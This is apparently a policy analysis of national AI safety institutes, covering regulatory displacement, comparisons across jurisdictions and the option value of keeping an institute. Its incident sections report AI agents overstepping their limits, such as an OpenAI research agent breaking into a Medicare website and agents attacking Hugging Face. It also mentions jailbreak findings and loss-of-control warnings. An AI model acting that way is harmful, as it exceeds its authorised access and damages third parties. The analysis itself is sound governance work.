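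However, ministers do cite the institute when asked about the missing law. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, told Narayan that Britain had a system of prior approval for medicines but not for AI. According to the committee's transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), he replied that existing regulators mostly check compliance after release, but that the government had built a capability "very uniquely, globally" in the institute to assess models and help developers reduce risks before release. He called this combination "an appropriate starting position". In April an MP or peer asked him what merit he saw in requiring independent safety assessments before anyone developed AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. In his written answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, he cited the institute's role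 in building evidence for government decisions.

These answers show how displacement could work, because each question about compulsory checks received a reply about voluntary ones. But they don't show why the government had no bill. Narayan also cited data protection, equality law and the existing regulators, and would presumably have relied on those more if the institute had not existed.

In August 2026 he said that Britain would consider regulation if voluntary testing no longer protected the public well enough, according to Sandle's Reuters report, *Britain says it is open to AI regulation*. He didn't name an event or a measure that would meet this condition. In September the institute did not have Anthropic's newest model, and the White House asked two companies to withhold other models from it. That month a government spokesperson said that "we should not assume" existing rules would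 always be enough, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). By December the government had still not committed to a date for a bill.

### What parliamentary committees concluded

Committees of both Houses have called for legislation with growing urgency. In a 2024 report on large language models, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee said the government's view of AI safety was too narrow. It also warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture as a few large companies raced to dominate the market, according to SCL.

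In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team, Research Professional News reported. The committee supported working through existing regulators but wanted the next government to legislate quickly if any of them lacked the necessary powers. It also asked the government to consider what criteria, such as measures of model performance, should trigger a decision to legislate, according to Tech Monitor. Published criteria would have made it much easier to detect whether the institute was displacing regulation, because a minister who saw the threshold crossed and did nothing would have had to explain why.

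By September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted a new AI law and an oversight body to regulate the whole supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

The most detailed assessment is *Guardrails for growth*, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026. The committee called UK AISI's work "invaluable" and wanted its access to talent protected, but stressed that the institute "is not a regulator". It wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee listed ten gaps, including the lack of a right of access to models, an agreed level of acceptable risk, independent checks on safety claims, compulsory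 incident reporting and a power to stop a release.

The committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from the institute. According to SCL, the regulator could require independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training, block a release and suspend a service. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, and the institute would supply the technical evidence.

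Seven of the committee's eleven members belong to Labour, the governing party. The committee admired the institute but still demanded a law, and it treated the institute's dependence on goodwill as a reason to pass one. So the institute has not made the MPs who know its work best complacent about regulation. But committees can only recommend, and the ministers who decide may think differently.

Two weeks later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek international agreement on safeguards before introducing a domestic law. The government plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to pursue this agreement, and the summit is in late November. The committee had said that seeking international agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

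If anything is displacing a British law at present, it is most likely these talks. The institute has a part in them because it is due to publish proposed technical standards for discussion, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. But the government could have put diplomacy first without an institute.

### Eight jurisdictions compared

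The table lists the binding rules on AI developers that were expected when each government founded or announced its institute, and what happened to those rules.

| Jurisdiction | Institute | Binding rules in prospect at the time | What became of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | November 2023 | None; Labour promised a law in 2024 | No bill by October 2026 |
| US | November 2023 | Executive order of October 2023 that made developers of the largest models report safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
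| EU | AI Office, early 2024 | AI Act, agreed in December 2023 | In force since August 2024, with duties phased in |
| Japan | February 2024 | Draft by a working group of the ruling party, with penalties | Law without penalties, May 2025 |
| South Korea | November 2024 | AI Basic Act, before parliament | Passed in December 2024; in force since January 2026 |
| Canada | November 2024 | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, before parliament since June 2022 | Lapsed in January 2025 |
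| India | Announced January 2025 | None | Official guidelines of November 2025 saw no need for a new AI law yet |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Mandatory guardrails, proposed in September 2024 | Government dropped them in December 2025 |

Australia best fits the charge that institutes delay binding regulation. Its government had proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI and for general-purpose models. It announced an institute on 25 November 2025 and published a National AI Plan without the guardrails a week later. The institute follows the voluntary British model, according to ITPro. It's natural to suspect that ministers offered the institute in place of the rules.

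But doubts about the guardrails predated the institute. In August 2025 *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), a press release from the campaign group Australians for AI Safety, described the government as divided over regulation. That month the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing the guardrails. Ministers who had been losing enthusiasm for months might have abandoned the guardrails without the institute, although it probably made the announcement easier.

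Australia is still pursuing some binding rules. TLT (2026), a law firm's monthly brief, reports plans to legislate a duty of care for AI companies and to strengthen privacy law. These measures mostly concern harm to consumers and workers. Australia's institute has begun testing frontier systems, but it lacks the kind of legal backing the guardrails would have provided.

The timing was similar in Canada, where the AI bill lapsed eight weeks after the institute's launch, but the institute played no part in the lapse. The bill had already been stuck for two and a half years when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation as prime minister on 6 January 2025 and suspended Parliament, which ended every unfinished bill. The institute might help explain why the next government did not promptly bring the bill back.

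South Korea is the clearest counterexample. Parliament passed the AI Basic Act a month after the institute opened, and the act provides for such an institute. The law includes safety duties for the largest models, but its penalties are light, at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government delayed fines for at least a year. A critic could argue that the institute made a weak law acceptable, but legislators faced industry pressure to keep it light in any case.

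In Japan, the ruling party's working group published its draft AI law in the same month that the government opened the institute. The eventual law relies on cooperation and has no fines. Japan had preferred voluntary AI guidelines for years before that, so one would have predicted this outcome without an institute. In March 2024, India's IT ministry told platforms to get government permission before releasing unreliable AI models, then withdrew the requirement within two weeks. India announced its institute ten months later.

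In the American case, the most direct link between an institute and a failed law comes from California. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and undergo audits. In his veto message he said that regulation should rest on evidence, and mentioned the guidance that the American institute was developing. His main objection was that the bill singled out models by size and cost regardless of their use, and he thought it could give the public a false sense of security. He was also under heavy pressure from technology companies and members of Congress to veto it. A year later he signed a milder law that requires developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, so the institute contributed at most to a year's delay and a weaker text.

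### What the EU AI Office can do

The EU had been working on the AI Act since 2021, well before anyone proposed an AI safety institute. Its AI Office is therefore weak evidence on whether institutes delay laws, but it shows what a government can do when its technical staff are backed by legal powers.

The act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission, to which the office belongs, gained its enforcement powers a year later. It can now demand documents and information. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or through outside experts, and it can require access through an interface or to the source code. It can ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from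 the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers cover models that a company puts on the EU market. They may not cover a model that a developer shares only with a few American partners, which would help explain why the office's legal right to information didn't get it early access to Mythos 5.1. Legal powers also don't supply people to test models. In 2026 the Commission said it would expand its ability to assess advanced models before they reach the market, according to TLT. The EU passed its law first and is still building the capacity to check compliance, whereas Britain built testing capacity first.

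### Other reasons for delay

Several of these governments had strong reasons, unrelated to testing, to avoid binding rules. Sandle describes a British government that sees AI as a driver of growth, wants to be a leading destination for AI investment, and has aligned itself more closely with the United States than with the EU. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the promised bill in order to align with the new Trump administration. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government that could not agree how far rules should go or which risks they should address.

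Britain's dependence on foreign models is another reason for delay. In July 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned that the country might not be able to rely even on its allies for access to advanced AI, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). Ministers who fear this will hesitate to pass a law that gives an American company a reason to withhold its products. Ritchie finds the argument that Britain should remove regulatory barriers to get the best possible access overstated. That argument would also apply to a country with no institute, since its businesses and hospitals would still want the models.

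The institute may make Britain more afraid to regulate AI companies. A government with no testers risks only its citizens' access to products if it regulates, while Britain also risks losing its early view of dangerous models. This seems the most plausible way for the institute to delay a law. No minister has publicly given this reason for the missing bill, but ministers would have little incentive to admit it.

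If the institute's success had been the main obstacle to legislation, its trouble in September 2026 should have made a bill more likely. Committees were demanding one within weeks, yet the government turned to the G20 instead. Three months is too short for a firm conclusion, but this suggests that other obstacles matter more.

### Whether testing makes a law easier to pass

Defenders of institutes sometimes argue the opposite, that testing makes regulation easier to introduce. A legislature that wants to require safety tests needs to know which tests work, and a new regulator needs people who can run them. An institute can also show ministers that a danger is real before it causes an accident.

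The British evidence gives this claim some support. In October 2026, UK AISI appeared before the business committee on the same day as former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and representatives of four developers. The committee proposed a bill five weeks later. In November, Prime Minister Burnham told MPs that the world needed guardrails and cited the institute's warning that AI could outpace human control, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

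It is much less clear that the institute changed anyone's mind. Sandle traces the renewed debate to OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures that their agents had attacked other organisations. Those incidents would have alarmed Parliament even if Britain had no testers. Burnham has so far responded to the warning with an international process and a new cabinet committee.

In California, a group of experts advised Newsom on proposals, published in November 2026, for compulsory independent testing and a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. One of them, the Stanford professor Rob Reich, had been a senior adviser to the American institute, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). His experience there may have influenced the advice, but he was already an expert on AI governance, so his role is weak evidence of the institute's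 influence.

An institute can also make a binding law cheaper to implement, though this doesn't give ministers a reason to want one. The Ada Lovelace Institute estimated in 2024 that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run effectively. UK AISI already receives £66 million, and a regulator that could use its tests and methods would have less to build from scratch.

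### Separate testers and regulators

If Britain legislates, it will have to decide whether UK AISI should enforce the rules. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute compared voluntary testing to a drug trial in which the manufacturer sets the standards and nobody can refuse approval. It asked Parliament to give UK AISI and other regulators the power to block unsafe releases. By July 2026 it was calling for a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

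The main argument for separating testing from regulation is that a company will tell testers more about a worrying result if they cannot use it to punish the company. Ritchie takes seriously the objection that regulation could make companies less candid, and he proposes creating two bodies with strict limits on the information that passes between them. He points out that financial regulation faced a similar problem decades ago, and that developers already trust UK AISI not to pass their secrets to the competition and communications regulators.

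A separate regulator would also reduce the risk of legitimation, because the institute's tests would more obviously be evidence for somebody else's decision.

But strict limits on what the institute can share could hide serious dangers from the regulator. Suppose the institute finds that a model can help amateurs make a pathogen, and the developer disagrees and prepares to launch. If the institute may not tell the regulator, the regulator could approve the model without knowing about the finding, and the public would trust an approval made without the best available evidence. The business committee's proposal partly avoids this problem, since developers would have to prove their safety claims to the regulator and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A sensible rule might also let the institute report findings of severe danger while keeping the rest confidential, though companies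 would then be most guarded about those dangers.

Ritchie is equally worried about relying on companies' goodwill. UK AISI currently gives them a useful free service, but a company that learns of a danger from the institute and releases the model anyway may be easier to sue for negligence. As models grow more dangerous, companies may therefore prefer not to know about the risks. He calls the institute possibly the world's best fire alarm but says that Britain still needs sprinklers and exits.

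Smaller countries would find it harder to separate testing from regulation, since a government with 20 specialists can't easily divide them between two bodies. It might do better to put them all in the regulator and accept less candour, or to rely on another country's tests, though it would then have to trust results it cannot repeat.

### How much eight cases can show

Six of the eight jurisdictions had binding rules in force, in parliament or proposed when their institutes began. Two of the six, the EU and South Korea, now have binding laws with penalties, so an institute doesn't always prevent legislation. The other four don't show that institutes usually prevent it, because Canada's bill died when parliament ended, Trump revoked the American order, and Japan had long preferred voluntary rules. Australia is the only likely example, and its government was already divided.

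Studying more countries would not help much without a good comparison group. Most countries with no institute also have no law on frontier developers, but few of them have the expertise or the influence over developers that would make such a law worth attempting. Governments that worry about AI are more likely to create both institutes and laws, which would make institutes look helpful even if they did nothing. Institutes would look harmful, again even if they did nothing, where governments founded them to avoid passing a law.

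The South Korean case can't show that institutes speed up legislation. The bill was already close to passing when the institute opened, and a month-old institute cannot have persuaded many legislators.

The best evidence would be cabinet papers or testimony from former officials, which could show whether British ministers dropped the 2024 bill because they thought the institute was enough, because they feared it would lose its access, or because they wanted American investment. Until such records appear, displacement remains possible in Australia and California and unproven in Britain. Critics should therefore focus more on an institute's tests than on the laws it might have prevented.

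## What institutes contribute to policy and information besides testing

An AI safety institute may be useful even if its tests are poor. It may set the agenda by influencing what a government discusses and when, and it may pass information between developers, other institutes and its own government. These benefits count against the claim of net harm only if something would have gone differently without the institute.

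### The letter of 29 November 2026

The strongest example of agenda-setting is a letter about the risks of advanced AI that UK AISI's two directors sent to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026. The institute published it the next day as de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The directors wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They were especially concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement, and thought it had come a lot closer in recent months.

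Burnham quoted the letter's warning that AI could outpace human control when he spoke on the Monday to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He included the directors' qualification that they remained "highly uncertain".

According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham called for international agreement on four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
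2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He wants the G20 countries to sign these as a "Manchester Compact" when Britain hosts their summit in November 2027. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered other countries the institute's expertise. The institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting in Miami.

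### How much the letter changed

Burnham had other reasons to speak about AI that day. The week before, a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, had forced some of its services offline. Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools, and that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. On 28 November, the day before the letter was dated, he had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

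The attack explains some of his announcements better than the letter does.

| Announcement | Likeliest cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of the attack and of all departments' cyber defences | The attack | Both would make sense without the letter |
| Human control of AI as the core principle | The letter, perhaps with the calls to developers | An attacker who uses AI tools is a different danger from AI that people cannot control |
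| Cabinet committee on AI | Unclear | The attack or the letter could justify it |
| AI at the top of the G20 agenda | Several causes | A former minister had already called for a treaty in September |
| Proposed international standards | The institute's expertise | Drafting them requires people who know how to test models |

AI was also on Burnham's agenda before November. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, he answered questions about it in the Commons on 9 September and had by then given AI minister Kanishka Narayan a seat at the cabinet table.

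The warning was not new either. In January 2026 a member of the House of Lords had quoted the institute's view that the worst case was a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" over advanced AI, according to Westminster Brief. Some of the evidence was also public. The institute had found that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, and by February it had lowered that estimate to under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. An attentive official could have shown a prime minister most of this months earlier, but the letter seems to have reached Burnham when he was ready to act on it.

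The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) collects the reactions of British commentators. The Financial Times wrote that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" for Burnham when he took office in July. Tom Ough of UnHerd thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to move him. That is plausible, but Ough is a journalist watching from outside.

Burnham had been talking to the institute for several days, and he asked it to publish the letter on the afternoon of the hearing. His office may also have wanted the letter to support an announcement it had already planned. If so, the letter itself changed little, although the earlier conversations might have changed a lot. Emails between Downing Street and the institute would settle whether the announcement was already planned.

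Without the institute, the attack would still have led to cyber reviews, but Burnham would have had to rely mainly on developers for a view of recursive self-improvement. Some of them were already alarmed. On the day of the hearing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to the Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV (2026). But developers have products and shares to sell. Darren Jones, the former minister who wanted a treaty, wrote in September that people's opinions ranged from the end of humanity to "marketing hype" before a stock market launch. A public body without a commercial interest can help a prime minister choose between those opinions.

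The institute could do this because it had spent three years testing models. A prime minister has more reason to quote a worried letter from people who have measured what the systems do than from people who have not. The British example therefore supports having an institute that tests well and also uses its results to inform policy, rather than one whose tests are uninformative.

So far the letter has produced promises. A cabinet committee might meet rarely, and the G20 might sign something vague or nothing. Other governments may also be less receptive. Donald Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

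### Agenda-setting by smaller institutes

Singapore has probably done more than any other small country to shape international discussion of AI safety. In April 2025 it brought together more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including the United States and China, to agree on research priorities. They divided the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. Singapore's institute followed this with a 2026 edition.

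A country on good terms with both Washington and Beijing may be able to host such a meeting more easily than either of them. The document gives researchers and funders a common list of problems, but it is much harder to find a government that made a decision because of it.

Japan's institute published guides to evaluating and red teaming AI systems in 2024. These help companies carry out tests already considered worth doing, which is useful but doesn't set the agenda. Likewise, any guidance from South Korea's institute on the safety duties in the country's AI law would implement decisions that legislators had already made.

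Political leaders can also set the agenda themselves. In September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a call for control of frontier AI. More than 20 countries backed it, including Singapore and Australia, according to *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (The Straits Times, 2026). Neither Finland nor Norway was a founding member of the international network of institutes.

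### Between developers and institutes

Developers can tell an institute about models and incidents that it has no other way to discover. Even a new institute can get a developer to promise this. Anthropic agreed to share findings about new capabilities and risks with Australia's institute and to take part in joint evaluations, according to the news report *‘Revolutionary’: Albo Inks Massive AI Deal*. The company has similar arrangements in the United States, Britain and Japan.

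Such promises are probably weakest for news of accidents, which a company has the most reason to withhold. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, a parliamentary committee asked the British government, in a letter published on the UK Parliament website, what reporting requirements applied and whether they were adequate. In late November, Burnham still hoped other countries would agree to quick reporting of incidents.

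Information flows more reliably from institutes to developers, because developers benefit from it. In September 2025 OpenAI described two flaws that the American institute had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a customer's behalf. An attacker could have combined them with other techniques to take over a customer's session, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day, but the product was already on sale, so customers had been exposed until then.

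Anthropic wrote the same month that government testers had found a universal jailbreak serious enough for the company to redesign part of its safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises two years of British tests, gives some evidence that safeguards are improving. The time the institute's red team needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, although the team still found one in every system it tested.

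Institutes don't deserve all the credit for finding weaknesses, because developers also run their own red teams and pay outsiders to look for flaws. Some of these weaknesses would have been discovered anyway, though perhaps after criminals had used them. Institutes probably contribute most where their testers know things that companies don't, such as how someone would make a biological weapon. Few small institutes employ such people, and a team that can't break a model's safeguards has no weaknesses to report to the developer.

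### Between institutes

The international network could let small institutes learn from larger ones. CSIS noted in 2024 that members could also avoid repeating each other's work, but that cooperation takes staff time and members needed clear goals to make it worthwhile.

*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) defends loose networks of this kind against proposals for a single global body. A network keeps working if one member fails, and members can try different approaches and see which succeed. The paper also cites Metcalfe's law, under which a network's value grows with the square of the number of its connection points.

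The law assumes that every pair of members has something to exchange. The ten founding members of the institutes' network form 45 pairs. Only Britain and the United States are known to test leading models before release, and 28 of the pairs include neither of them. Those pairs can still compare methods or swap translated test questions, but they can't share information about unreleased models unless one member has learned it elsewhere.

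The network's joint tests have mostly been about testing methods. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first one, on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They tested its academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and how often it made up facts when answering from a supplied text. One purpose was to find out why teams that run the same test can get different results.

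Singapore led a larger exercise that tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Nine members took part, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to look for five kinds of failure, such as help with violent crime or leaks of private information. Both AI graders and human reviewers judged the answers. The participants found that the strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI graders varied by language and kind of harm. They concluded that testers needed translations adapted to each culture and clearer instructions for human reviewers.

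A third exercise tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking. The participants said they were more interested in how to test agents than in how the models scored.

The multilingual exercise is the best evidence that smaller institutes can contribute knowledge that larger ones lack. A British team working alone would probably not have written good prompts in Kiswahili. But developers had already released the models in the first two exercises before testing began. Joint tests have improved institutes' methods, but there is no public sign that the tests have changed a launch.

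### From an institute to its own government

An institute inside a government can pass on information that officials would not publish. In February 2025 UK AISI set up a team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on criminal uses of AI, including making images of child sexual abuse. The institute also works with the government's defence scientists and cybersecurity centre, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

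It's hard to judge how useful this work is, because the public sees the teams and partnerships but not the advice. Failures are easier to see, and one in Australia involved every channel except the one between institutes.

### The Medicare portal

In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres and Charlton, the ministers responsible, said Australia's institute would share information and support "timely actions" against risks, as well as evaluate new capabilities.

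On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent that the company had asked to research medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards, retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

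Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister released to parliament. News of the breach took about three months to reach the institute.

| Period | Length | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI had not recorded the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI knew and had not told Australia |
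| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | OpenAI had emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, but the institute and the prime minister's office did not know |

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August and may have known of it earlier. On 10 September it emailed a Services Australia address for public tip-offs. Staff there did not see the message for almost 36 hours and did not confirm the flaw until 15 September. The institute, the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach after nine days.

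No institute could have discovered the breach by testing models, because the agent was working inside OpenAI and the evidence was in the company's records and on an old government website. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

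Outsiders couldn't have afforded OpenAI's search for similar incidents. The company was using about 7,000 graphics processors to review 50 petabytes of data and spending more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, UK AISI's annual budget would last about half a year.

The institute could have shortened the later delays if OpenAI had told it promptly. Kwon said the company wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. That wait accounts for at least 29 days, and an institute with no right to the information could not have prevented it.

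The last nine days are more awkward for the institute. An email released by its parent department, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), shows that OpenAI had earlier given officials there a confidential briefing on its plan to open an Australian office. OpenAI therefore knew how to reach the department, yet it reported the breach to a public inbox. Kwon explained that staff saw a technical matter and wanted to contact "the technical counterparties", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Evidently they did not think of the institute as the place to report a breach. Contact between leaders did not help either. Australia's deputy prime minister travelled to California in early September to meet Sam Altman, although it is unclear whether Altman knew of the breach at the time.

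The delay happened mainly because OpenAI had no duty to report, though the institute was also very young, and a better-known one might have received the email. After the public criticism, the company began reporting faster. It told the government of New South Wales about a later incident within 48 hours, and Kwon attributed the speed to real-time monitoring of OpenAI's models during tests.

After the breach, the institute was one of several bodies that carried out a rapid review, which produced 18 recommendations on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). One was to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government accepted all 18 but did not publish the findings, so outsiders can't tell which recommendations came from the institute.

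The government also promised a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly. The institute would carry out the checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. This weakens the suspicion that Australia founded an institute to avoid binding rules, since ministers promised such rules less than a year after dropping the earlier guardrails. A security failure seems to have prompted the promise more than anything the institute published.

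The plan could give the institute information it now lacks, but much of it is undecided. The law firm Piper Alderman notes in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) that the announcement did not mention limits on how the government may use what companies disclose in incident reports. Without such limits, companies may report as little as the law allows. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people capable of testing the models would come from. If the government doesn't find them, the mandatory checks will reveal little, but the legal requirement will still give the public a reason to trust the companies.

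### Whether an adviser or a university could do the same

A critic might accept that governments need this knowledge but argue that a minister could get it without an institute, by hiring a few advisers or funding a university group. Five advisers would cost $1.75 million a year by the Institute for Progress's estimate, far less than even a small institute. No developer would mention them in a system card, so the public could not mistake their advice for a check.

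According to the UK government, Jade Leung was both the prime minister's adviser on AI and UK AISI's chief technology officer when the institute published its *Trends Report*. A critic can say that the institute's influence came partly from having one of its leaders advise the prime minister, while a defender can say that Leung's advice was better because she could draw on the work of a hundred testers.

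An adviser working alone would depend on what companies publish and on other people's tests. Advisers also leave and take their contacts with them. The parliamentary letter about the Hugging Face attack raised concern that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had accepted a global lobbying role. Staff leave institutes too, but their test questions, records and colleagues remain there.

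University groups are freer than government institutes to criticise ministers and companies, and METR and Apollo Research have had early access to models without being part of a government. But outsiders find it harder to see secret intelligence or to work inside a ministry on crime. They may also struggle to be heard in a crisis. After the Medicare breach, Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, gave her recommendations to a newspaper while the institute helped write the official ones.

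For Britain, the objection is fairly weak, because a few advisers couldn't run the tests that give UK AISI's advice its weight.

The case against a separate testing body is much stronger in a country whose institute sees no unreleased models. An adviser outside the institute could read the British and American reports just as well. The government wouldn't need an institute to take part in the international network either. Australia was a founding member in 2024, a year before it announced its institute. Advising the cabinet and attending international meetings therefore don't justify a separate testing body on their own.

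Incident reports are a better reason to have some permanent staff. Somebody has to receive them at any hour and know whom to warn. An existing cybersecurity agency could do that, but its analysts might treat a case like the Medicare breach as an ordinary intrusion. An AI specialist would also ask OpenAI what instructions the agent had, which safeguards were off, and whether other copies of the model had done the same. A government could put a few such specialists in its cybersecurity agency without building a testing laboratory or publicly claiming to check anyone's models.

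## Whether a small institute is worth keeping for later expansion

A government with little use for an AI testing body today may badly need one in five years, and a small institute has option value if the government can expand it then. In November 2023 the British AI minister, Viscount Camrose, applied similar reasoning to public computing capacity. He said Britain's spending on it put the country in a good position to acquire its own large language model later, which he called "retaining optionality", according to the Communications and Digital Select Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023).

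A government could defend almost any unused office by saying it might be useful one day, so the argument for keeping a small institute for later expansion needs a test that an institute can fail.

### A test for keeping the institute

A government should keep a small institute for its option value if p × B × s is greater than c + h, where:

- p is the chance that the country will need serious oversight of AI during the period in question.
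- B is the value of having that oversight sooner than if the government had started from nothing.
- s is the share of the institute's capacity that survives until then and that the government can expand.
- c is the cost of running the institute in the meantime.
- h is the harm from false reassurance in the meantime.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a government plans to run an institute for five years at £10 million a year, so c is £50 million. If the government estimates p at 20% and B at £500 million, then p × B is £100 million.

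| s | h | p × B × s | c + h | Keep the institute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | £60m | £50m | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0 | £30m | £50m | No |
| 0.6 | £15m | £60m | £65m | No |
| 0.7 | £15m | £70m | £65m | Yes |

The institute breaks even at s = 0.5 if it does no harm, and at s = 0.65 if the harm h is £15 million. If it also gives the government useful advice, the value of that advice reduces the institute's net cost.

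Someone who thinks serious oversight is very unlikely to be necessary can reject the institute without considering s. At p = 5%, p × B is only £25 million, which is less than the cost even if all the capacity survives. But people who call the institutes theater usually want stricter oversight, so they can hardly set p that low. They may well agree with defenders about p and B, and the budget is usually public, so the remaining disagreement would be about s and h.

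A higher p does not always strengthen the case for the institute, because false reassurance probably does most of its damage if the danger is real. Suppose it does £75 million of damage if the danger arrives and none otherwise, so that h is £15 million at p = 20%. If p doubles to 40%, h doubles to £30 million, but the institute is worthwhile at s = 0.6, because the benefit of £120 million exceeds the total cost of £80 million. At s = 0.15, though, B × s is £75 million, so the expected benefit and harm cancel out whatever p is. Showing that AI is more dangerous than the critics think would therefore not justify keeping the institute.

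### How fast institutes have grown

Britain's institute began in spring 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce and had changed its name twice by November. Camrose told the Lords committee that the government had committed £400 million, or about £65 million a year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute kept demonstrating its value. It had hired 23 researchers by February 2024. By the end of that year it had 130 staff, 60 of them researchers, according to ZDNet Korea's *[AI는 지금] 英 정부, AI 보안연구소에 '1천200억원' 쏟았다…한국은?*. More recent counts range from roughly 100 to 200, probably because they include different kinds of staff.

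Its annual budget, though, has hardly changed, at £66 million in 2025. Britain therefore gave a new institute a large budget from the start, and hiring took more than a year to catch up. It didn't enlarge a small, cheap institute when the need arose. This is good evidence of how fast a rich government can hire testers, but weaker evidence that a government can expand an institute of ten or twenty people.

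The extra £120 million announced in October 2026 is a better test, because the institute was already working when the government decided to expand it. AFP reported that incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had pressured governments to act. The announcement came about three months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and two days after governments and companies shut down websites because AI had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

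If the money covers four years, it will raise the institute's budget by nearly half, but hiring testers with it will take time. The institute added about 37 researchers in the ten months to the end of 2024, and at that pace it would need about 16 months to hire another 60.

The same Budget gave £40 million to a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Someone who favors keeping an institute for later expansion might have expected the government to give that job to the one it already had. The unit's separate budget suggests that it sits outside the institute. If so, even the best-established institute did not provide everything the government wanted for a new task, though this may be because investigators need different skills from testers.

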